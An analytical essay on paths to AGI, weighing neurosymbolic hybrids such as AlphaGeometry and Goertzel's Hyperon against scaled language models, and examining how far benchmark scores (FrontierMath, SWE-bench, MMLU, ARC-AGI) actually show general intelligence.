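DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, is a clear success for a designed hybrid, solving geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to deduce everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't yield a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again.

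| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| The symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry, with both parts | 25 |

The engine doesn't make invalid steps, but it has no way to pick out the useful lines from the countless ones it could draw. The language model makes good guesses, and its bad ones only waste time. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26 of the problems.

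The engineers had written the rules of geometry into the engine, though, and few other fields have such complete rules. By July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind had also reached gold-medal standard on that year's Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a geometry engine. AlphaGeometry's designed part gave it an advantage for only about eighteen months.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a hybrid system on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. One half of the hybrid is their program AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. Alone, it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the previous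 year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored about 28% on the public leaderboard, so AlexNot seems to have added about four points, if the two scores are comparable. Frontier language models score much higher on these puzzles but cost far more.

The case for a hybrid that invents new ideas is weaker. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net that always has some small holes. He thinks people form new concepts by continually revising a graph of old ones, and that a model with fixed parameters can't do this. In the company's demonstration, an engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model,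 and got a similar design. Scientists had been publishing papers on butterfly-inspired lattices for decades, so either system could have drawn on them.

Sutton sees the Bitter Lesson as a reason to expect hybrids to lose in the end. Scientific American reports that he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". It also quotes LeCun calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. LeCun presumably means that a network learns through many small adjustments, whereas a rule either applies or doesn't, so often no small change would make it slightly better. AlphaGeometry avoids this difficulty by training only the network and leaving the symbolic engine fixed, which works when people already know the rules.

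### Whether a model that writes code is already a hybrid

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, places a language model inside ordinary software and lets it write and run programs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus calls the system "plainly neurosymbolic", although he thinks its symbolic code is a mess. He argues that adding some symbolic AI in the right places can do much more than scaling alone.

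A language model that works with a proof checker would count too. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker, a symbolic program, accepts it only if every step follows. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. That would be an extraordinary result, but mathematicians would still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, because a checker verifies only the proof of the statement it is given.

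Critics think this definition of a hybrid is too generous. In a Hacker News discussion that NotInOurNames started, one commenter objected that a code interpreter isn't part of the machine that learns, and that using Python doesn't make a person symbolic either. Another accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that language models are the wrong approach to the much weaker claim that they need a code interpreter.

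If AGI means a system that can do certain things, the first objection doesn't matter much, because a model that solves the ten-disk puzzle by running a program has still solved it. The choice of development path depends more on who makes the symbolic part. Anthropic's engineers wrote the harness, but the model writes the programs, and it learned to do so from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Further scaling should make those programs better.

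So Claude Code supports Marcus's view that a capable system will use symbols, but it also suggests that researchers don't have to design most of them. A company can accept that capable systems will use symbols and still keep scaling, as Anthropic has. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) admit that the field is a "broad church". Because it is so broad, examples of successful hybrids are easy to find, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

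The paths would really separate if symbols had to take part in the learning itself. d'Avila Garcez (2025) favours something like this in *Neurosymbolic AI*. He wants systems to compress what they have learned and reuse it as symbolic knowledge, and he argues that this would address the unreliability of current AI better than ever more computing power. To support the claim that symbols are necessary for learning, researchers would need to find a kind of task on which such a system keeps succeeding while a language model of equal size with a code interpreter keeps failing.

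### Cognitive synergy, OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel's designs have many more parts than AlphaGeometry. They are based on cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on several components working together and largely fails when some are missing. His OpenCog project dates from 2008, and its successor, Hyperon, is a rewrite of the same basic design.

Both centre on a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes it as a metagraph, which is a network of nodes and links in which a link can also point to other links. The system can therefore store "Anna believes that the shop is closed" by linking Anna to the link between the shop and being closed. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that several algorithms read and change this store and help one another.

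Suppose such a system has to find out why a customer's parcels keep arriving late. A logical reasoner could draw millions of inferences from what the system knows, nearly all of them useless. An attention component limits the reasoner to facts that have recently mattered, and a pattern-finder finds that the late parcels all went through one depot. The reasoner then checks whether a problem at the depot would explain the delays. Each of the three components would have made little progress without the others.

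Hyperon also stores its algorithms in the Atomspace, so one part of the system can inspect and rewrite another. Programmers write these algorithms in a new language called MeTTa, which *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes as Hyperon's lowest-level "language of thought". Hyperon can also include neural networks, including language models, as a "Neural Space" that MeTTa programs query the same way they query the Atomspace.

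By 2026 the Hyperon project had produced a good deal of infrastructure but little evidence of general intelligence. According to the project's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, the first public release includes a fast Atomspace and MeTTa, and serves as a shared "brain space" in which others can build. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel says the agent OmegaClaw is the first thing from Hyperon that an average person can chat with. It runs on ordinary language models with a thin layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. He says it is not yet human-level AGI and still lacks several parts, including good control over which inferences to pursue and a way to create new concepts.

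His main example is a conversation with one such agent about a mathematical paper on honesty that he had written with help from language models. The agent objected that a theorem assumed an agent could detect its own inconsistencies. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper. The objection was sensible, but the agent seems to have described the incident it offered as evidence inconsistently. It first wrote that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but later wrote that the challenge had exposed two. According to Goertzel's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but the agent said the new code wasn't yet running in its main loop.

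Goertzel says these agents feel different from an ordinary chatbot, but he doesn't report testing the same language model on the same tasks with and without the Hyperon layer. That comparison would show whether the designed parts contribute anything yet.

Goertzel remains confident about the path. In the AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he said serious AGI researchers understand that scaling language models won't reach full human-level AGI. He expects AGI in 2029, according to Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

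### Why a half-built system might lose to a simple one

In June 2011 Goertzel and his colleague Jared Wigmore asked why nobody had found a good way to tell whether a project was, say, halfway to AGI. Researchers had suggested plenty of tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, answering questions about a story or learning an unfamiliar video game. But for every test, some researchers suspected that a clever team could pass it without making much progress towards AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, offer this explanation:

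1. Human-level AGI depends on several components interacting. As a simplified example, a system with all ten necessary components might be generally intelligent, one with eight badly impaired, and one with six or seven able to do hardly anything.
2. Components that have to work with many others are harder to make, or more complicated, than components that work alone.
3. For any given task, some much simpler system will therefore do better than six of the ten components.
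4. So a test of partial progress will favour the simpler system, and a lack of impressive results doesn't show that a project is on the wrong path.

They call the combination "tricky cognitive synergy". They say they have proved nothing and would be delighted if someone found a good test. They also admit that no theorist has actually produced a list of ten necessary components.

Goertzel and Wigmore base the second premise on their own work, in which fitting an algorithm into OpenCog usually took more effort than preparing a similar one for use alone. This is plausible, and most programmers have had the same experience. But it implies only that the integrated part takes more effort. The third premise is true of every task only if that extra effort also outweighs whatever the six components gain from sharing knowledge, and they don't show that it does.

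The third premise also concerns one task at a time. A test with many tasks doesn't necessarily favour a general system, because a developer can combine many narrow programs and add a rule for choosing between them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, including Goertzel, 2012) calls this the "big switch statement". It proposes a few dozen related tasks in surroundings that the developers can't know beforehand, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. Adams and colleagues also thought the coffee test would be extremely difficult to cheat, because teaching a robot to learn household tasks would be cheaper than preparing it for every kitchen.

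Goertzel reached a similar view in the comments on the 2011 post. He thought a varied set of unannounced tasks might be too hard for both narrow programs and collections of them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly even on this test until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump and go on to improve steadily.

These are different reasons for a low score. Better testing solves the problem if narrow systems win only because their developers know the test, but it helps little if half-built systems can do almost nothing, because any test would have little to measure.

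### Six parts out of ten

A toy model helps to show how much depends on the tasks. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real system. Suppose that AGI needs ten parts and that each task needs a random selection of them. A system solves a task if it has every part the task needs, and otherwise fails completely. The chance of solving a task that needs k parts is

C(m, k) / C(10, k)

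where m is the number of parts that exist and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With six parts built, for example, 20 of the 120 possible three-part combinations are available, or about 17%.

| Parts built | Tasks needing 1 part | Tasks needing 3 parts | Tasks needing 6 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 47% | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

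On tasks that need six parts, a system with six of its ten parts solves one in 210, and adding the tenth part raises the score more than the first nine combined. A shortcut program that solved 5% of these tasks would score about ten times as high as the six-part system, even if it could not be developed any further. Goertzel and Wigmore worry about this situation.

On tasks that need a single part, however, scores rise in step with the number of parts, so synergy hides progress only if testers choose tasks that need many parts. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, pointed out in the comments that planning draws on many abilities, so a test can show that a patient has trouble with planning without showing which part of the brain is at fault. Psychologists would like simpler tasks for finding the damage, but Michael noted that simple tasks are also the easiest for narrow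 AI to solve.

A shortcut program is less of a problem when developers compare versions of their own system. If they know it contains no shortcuts, even the difference between 0.5% and 13% is useful, and they could measure it with a thousand tasks. A funder who sees only the scores of rival projects has more trouble ruling out shortcuts. Goertzel accepted in the comments that people working within one approach can measure their progress if they trust its principles.

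The model is too strict in one respect, because real parts can often substitute for each other. A system with poor memory can take notes, and one that reasons badly can try many answers and check them. Each substitute reduces the effect of a missing part and makes the final jump smaller.

### How much failure the argument excuses

Any project without results could use this argument. Hopeless projects and promising half-built ones would both fail the tests, and the developers of either could say that the last few parts would change the result. Goertzel and Wigmore write that they do not want to avoid testing, but their argument can still be convenient, whatever their motives.

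Judging by the toy model, this argument is reasonable early in a project but becomes much less so as developers claim to approach completion. A system with six parts would fail ten six-part tasks in a row about 95% of the time, almost as often as a system that could never succeed, so its failure would be very weak evidence that the project was on the wrong path. A system with nine parts would fail all ten less than 1% of the time, so ten failures should greatly worry developers who believe they are nearly finished.

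That limit works only if someone specifies which parts are necessary. Otherwise, a team can always conclude that it needs another. The argument also gives no reason to prefer OpenCog to other failed designs, since at most it explains why poor results shouldn't count heavily against any of them.

### Evolution and language models

Evolution seems to be a counterexample. Natural selection couldn't keep a useless two-thirds of a brain for millions of years until the remaining third appeared. Each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had, so at least one route to human intelligence must have had useful intermediate stages.

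Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that in most designs a small improvement in behaviour may require an enormous change in the mechanism. Through trial and error, evolution found a group of designs where small changes work, so he would keep AI designs close to the human one. This saves the idea of synergy but makes it less helpful to Goertzel, whose design differs from the brain in many ways. It also doesn't settle whether intermediate systems can pass tests, because animals competed with other animals and never with programs written for a single task.

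Goertzel and Wigmore's comparison with two-thirds of a human brain also has problems. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk, talk and attend school. A defender could answer that the hemispheres largely duplicate each other and that a child's brain reorganises itself, so losing a hemisphere is not like losing five parts out of ten. But a system with so much duplication also depends less on having every part.

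Language models are a more serious counterexample to the idea that a system can hardly do anything until its last parts arrive, because they have improved gradually and measurably. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, points to the rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models also reached milestones in a fairly natural order, from passing a bar exam in 2023 to silver-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold-medal results in 2025.

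Language models also count against the claim that narrow systems win at every task. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a general system that nobody would have called finished, beat the best earlier results on six of seven academic benchmarks, even though developers had tuned some of the earlier systems for the benchmark. Narrow programs still win at some tasks, such as chess.

Goertzel can reply that all this progress is on a different path. If language models can't reach AGI, their rising scores measure progress towards something else, and a half-built Hyperon might be closer to AGI while scoring lower. This reply is consistent, but it needs separate evidence that language models will stop short of AGI, and such evidence has become harder to find as they have done more of what people thought they couldn't. Goertzel's own agent also uses a language model for conversation, so progress in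 language models is partly progress on his path too.

A large network may develop its own interacting parts during training, and its intelligence may depend on synergy between them. If so, synergy is no reason for people to design the parts, and it evidently didn't prevent the network from improving gradually.

### Which observations would count against it

Goertzel's prediction about unannounced tasks is the most testable part of the theory. The interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 come close to the test he described, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them with both harnesses that AGI Society mentions. Either Astra has passed the critical level of completeness, or an incomplete system can do well on such a test, or puzzles in one format are not varied enough to count. Goertzel could give the last explanation, because he asked for tasks that were "qualitatively different from each other". A high score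 on a much more varied set, from a system that clearly lacked several of the abilities on his list, would be hard to reconcile with his prediction.

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (August 2026), Goertzel proposed a programme of tests for Hyperon. His team would add one mechanism at a time, measure its effect on many abilities, and then keep it, set it aside or reject it. He now expects a good component to help on many measures even before the others exist, with an occasional large jump when several start working together. This is milder than the 2011 hypothesis. In the toy model, if every task needed six parts, the first five would add nothing, and a team following this procedure would set aside or reject all five.

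To separate synergy from the value of single parts, he suggests testing every combination of a few mechanisms. With two of them, X and Y, the synergy is

score with both − score with X − score with Y + score with neither

GPT-4 solved no problems by itself. If the same would have been true of AlphaGeometry's language model, the synergy between AlphaGeometry's two parts was 25 − 14 − 0 + 0, or 11 problems. Testing every combination in this way is practical for three mechanisms, which have eight combinations, but not for twenty, which have more than a million.

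Another of his suggestions would help with testing a half-built system. If an agent keeps getting lost in a maze, researchers can give it a perfect map and see whether it then finds its way. They could also put perfect substitutes in place of parts that nobody has built yet, and so test the real parts in something like a complete system. A perfect map is easy to supply, but some substitutes, such as a perfect judge of which facts are relevant, may be as hard to build as AGI. Where researchers can supply the missing part, though, incompleteness is no longer a good explanation for failure.

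Goertzel acknowledges that his mechanisms might fail to produce any synergy, and that his team did not yet have its set of tests. The team could make the hypothesis much easier to check by publishing a list of the necessary parts and the scores it expects after adding each one. It would be evidence against synergy if the parts raised scores about as much separately as together, and evidence against the design if the complete system still failed unfamiliar tasks. If AGI grew gradually out of a single trained network without designed parts, that would refute the claim that general intelligence needs them, even if Hyperon eventually worked too.

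## What a benchmark score shows about general intelligence

Goertzel and Wigmore worried that tests would underrate a half-built general system. With today's models, people more often argue about the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from a high score that a system is generally intelligent. That conclusion needs several premises besides the score itself:

1. The system scored high on a benchmark for some ability, such as mathematical reasoning.
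2. The benchmark's questions and answers are correct.
3. The questions were new to the system.
4. The questions represent the ability as a whole.
5. The ability carries over to real work.
6. A system with this ability also has the others that general intelligence requires.
7. So the system is generally intelligent.

Most of these premises concern construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Bean and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to test can misdirect research as well as support false claims.

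### Faulty questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematical problems written by experts. It belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

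If a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%, and a model could do better only by reproducing the mistakes. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty version therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much any of them could do, which is what claims about AGI depend on.

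SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that isn't in the problem description. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scored much above 84% would have to meet some of these hidden requirements by luck or from memory.

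Checking only the problems that models fail also biases an audit. The audit finds errors that lower scores, but it misses problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, because models seem to have solved those problems.

Correcting a benchmark also makes scores harder to compare, because the corrected version is a different test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as depending on the model, the version of the test and the testing procedure. On this view, if a newer model scores higher on the corrected FrontierMath than an older model did on the original, that is not evidence of progress until someone runs both models on the same version.

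### Questions the system has seen

Pretraining data include much of the public internet, and therefore many public benchmarks. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and text that could have been in the training data.

They also cite an experiment on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced exactly the missing option 57% of the time. Some of these could be guessed, such as when the other options were 10, 20 and 30. But knowing a subject well doesn't usually help you guess which wrong answer an examiner invented, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of the questions.

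This is evidence that the model had seen the test, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured this effect for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty and compared each model's accuracy on the two sets. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The best models of the time had almost no drop.

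Contamination did occur, but it explained little of the leading models' success at school arithmetic. That result may not extend to harder tests, because a model that can already do arithmetic gains little from remembering an answer, but it might solve a research problem only because it remembers the solution.

Benchmark developers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. Wohnig and colleagues object that the holder alone decides who may take the test and how to score it. FrontierMath has a related problem, because OpenAI supports the project and, as Epoch disclosed in early 2025, had access to most of the problems.

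Keeping test questions secret also ensures only that their wording is new. The arithmetic problems that Zhang's team wrote were new, but they called for the same few methods as the old ones, so their generalization difficulty, in Chollet's terms, was low. A system that answers them correctly can do school arithmetic, which GSM8K was meant to test, but this is hardly evidence that it can learn a new subject.

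### What the tasks leave out

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises the review, many of the benchmarks used an unclear or contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure. For 27% of the benchmarks, the developers chose at least some tasks by convenience sampling, meaning they took whatever was easy to obtain.

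Exam questions are convenient for benchmarks because they already come with answers. But they cover only what an examiner can ask and mark in a few hours, and adding more questions doesn't make up for what they leave out. For example, a medical exam with ten thousand questions still doesn't include a frightened patient who fails to mention the important symptom.

Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems. If a model could solve half of all problems of that kind, the standard error of its score would be

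√(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. A score anywhere from 35% to 65% would be unsurprising, so a five-point lead on such a test means little unless it recurs elsewhere.

Choosing questions because current models fail them distorts scores in a different way. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, kept questions that certain chosen models had answered wrongly. Wohnig and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, A and B, that each solve half of all tasks. If someone builds a test from tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. Selecting questions that the chosen models failed likewise lowers those models' scores and makes the next model look like a bigger advance than it is.

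Nearly all benchmark tasks are also closed. Someone has already stated the problem, supplied the relevant information and decided what counts as an answer. Real situations are often open-ended. A hospital manager investigating why waiting times have risen may discover that two departments count them differently, that the figures for March are wrong and that the best remedy is something nobody had suggested. She also has to decide when she knows enough to act. To turn her problem into a benchmark question, a tester would have to settle most of these matters in advance, which would remove much of the difficulty.

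Testers can set longer, messier tasks and have experts judge the results. This makes the test more representative but also more expensive, and the experts often disagree. The cheapest tasks to score are therefore a biased sample of what people do.

### From writing code to releasing software

Coding is a good place to check whether an ability carries over to real work, because models do well on coding benchmarks and software projects leave detailed public records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who didn't.

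The effects on coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, differed greatly from the effects on finished products. MIT Sloan gives the figures for projects and releases.

| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Coding activity, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Coding activity, with interactive agents as well | 140% |
| Coding activity, with autonomous agents as well | 180% |
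| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows what this implies. Suppose that AI's work and people's work count equally and people's effort stays fixed:

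output = (0.5 × AI^(−3) + 0.5 × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI's contribution grows by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain in the whole.

These results are consistent with the models coding very well, because companies may be slow to reorganise around them. But deciding what to build and checking that it works are also cognitive tasks that an AGI would have to do. If agents could do them reliably, people would hold up production much less. The gap between coding activity and releases is therefore evidence about both the abilities that coding benchmarks omit and how companies work, but the data don't separate the two.

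In an earlier experiment, the gap between scores and usefulness was even larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, even though the models behind those tools could already solve about half or more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This finding is out of date, and METR's attempt to update it failed. It began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are (METR, 2026).

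### Why a test for people can mislead about machines

Premise 6 is easy to overlook because it holds fairly well for people. Someone who passes a bar examination can almost certainly also read a calendar, remember a client's name and notice when a question makes no sense, so the examiners don't need to test for these abilities.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Later research confirmed this across many tests and populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that a single factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. When two abilities are correlated, a test of one helps predict the other. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, someone two standard deviations above average in one ability will on average be one standard deviation above average in the other.

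But this correlation describes people. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any mathematician but can't follow a conversation. Language models have a much wider range of abilities, but they too can excel at one task and do poorly at another that people find easier. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts human understanding, which mostly builds up smoothly from beginner to expert, with the "jagged" abilities of AI systems. Some models could solve research-level mathematical problems and still claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

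Developers usually fix such famous mistakes, so no single example proves much about current models. Human exams test abilities in which people differ and leave out those that nearly everyone has, but a machine may lack the omitted abilities. Researchers have to compare AI systems with each other to learn whether one ability is a sign of others in those systems.

### Why scores rise together

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so a model that does better than others at mathematics usually also does better at coding. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This correlation is the best evidence for premise 6.

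The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this agreement. It combines 41 benchmarks by assuming that each model has a single number for its capability, much as a chess player has a rating, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27% and one with a capability of 150 about 73%. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

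The index gives each model one number because it assumes a single capability, so the evidence that only one exists has to come from how well those numbers fit the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, they fit very well. A separate analysis without that assumption found one component that accounted for about half the variation in the scores.

The formula would fit worse if the index included people. It predicts that a test-taker with more capability will have a higher expected score on every benchmark. But in 2024 most people beat the leading models at simple visual puzzles and did worse than them on graduate-level science questions, and the formula can't produce both results from a single capability number for each test-taker.

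The correlations are also partly due to models improving over time. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Likewise, almost any two abilities will correlate across models if the sample runs from the weak models of 2019 to the strong ones of 2025. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

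Krakauer looked at shorter periods in "The Rise and Fall of G". On four common benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. This may mean models were starting to specialise, but the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm specialisation.

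Even a strong correlation between current models' scores on different benchmarks could have two different causes that would produce much the same scores. Epoch's article calls these causes "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

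The contingent case closely resembles system A from the earlier thought experiment, whose developers trained it on each job separately. Its scores on accounting, translation and programming would all rise together during development, but none of that training would help it with a new occupation. So correlated scores don't show that a system can learn like system B.

Epoch's article offers weak evidence for the contingent case. Its analysis found a second component, smaller than the general one, that gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts through software and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models equally outstanding at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and later models may not fit this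 pattern.

A better test would give models an unusual task that no developer had prepared for and check whether the general component predicted their scores. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what developers have prepared for.

### Two attempts to test the whole range

If one ability doesn't reliably indicate others, testers can measure each one. Burnell and his colleagues at Google DeepMind propose ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list describes what a system can do without specifying how, so it isn't designed to favour any development path.

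Burnell and colleagues would then test a system in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. The tasks are secret, and an independent party checks them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, including access to the same tools.
3. Testers plot the system's position among these people for each faculty.

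The result is a profile across ten faculties instead of a single score. A system that scores below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real situations. A system that scores above the median in all ten would do at least as well as half of the people sampled in each.

Scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is harder than matching a typical person. If the faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would do it. The faculties are correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fail. A system could therefore fail this standard and still be about as capable overall as an ordinary adult.

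The protocol addresses the premises about novelty and representation, but much of it still needs tests that don't exist. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks cover worst: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Chollet and Sutskever consider learning central, so the dispute about scaling is partly about an ability that nobody yet measures well. Burnell and colleagues also say their profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

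*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already scored AI systems with a similar method. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
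|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing long-term memories are the most informative part of the table. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but by this measure it had made no progress in lasting learning. Patel and Karpathy had the same complaint about the models they used. But the table is over a year old and describes much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

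Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that got 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would receive nine points for its speed, as if being fast made up for being unable to remember anything new. This is a fair criticism of the totals below 100, but it doesn't affect the definition, because a system reaches 100 only with full marks for every ability. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was 57% of the way to AGI. If the missing abilities are the hardest to build, or if abilities depend on one another as Goertzel supposes, the remaining 43 points could take much longer than the first 57.

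Hendrycks and Burnell also treat tools differently. Burnell's team would test a system with its harness, so a system that saved good notes could earn credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues try to isolate each ability, and they regard very long prompts and external search as workarounds for poor memory. Their method is better for finding what a model lacks, while Burnell's is better for predicting what people can do with the system. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

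Using a theory of human abilities raises the same problem as using human tests. Psychologists arrived at these ten abilities by studying how people differ. Machine abilities might group differently, so a machine could have one skill but lack another that always accompanies it in people. Testing many narrow skills within each ability reduces this risk but can't remove it.

### Measuring generality instead

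In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence. They say that intelligence tests for AI tend to make three assumptions: that systems should be general, that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that intelligence is a real property that explains performance. They think only the first is needed. They treat generality first of all as a system's average performance over the range of tasks it might face.

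Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports. Another treats only handball and badminton as essential, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but no single setting of it suits the sports' conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim for generality without believing in athletic intelligence, but not that athletic intelligence doesn't exist, since they stipulate that the third engineer fails.

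They also report that models that scored higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles weren't consistently the ones users preferred in LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers. This counts against treating puzzle scores as a guide to usefulness. But users may prefer an answer for its tone or formatting, so this mismatch doesn't show that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence.

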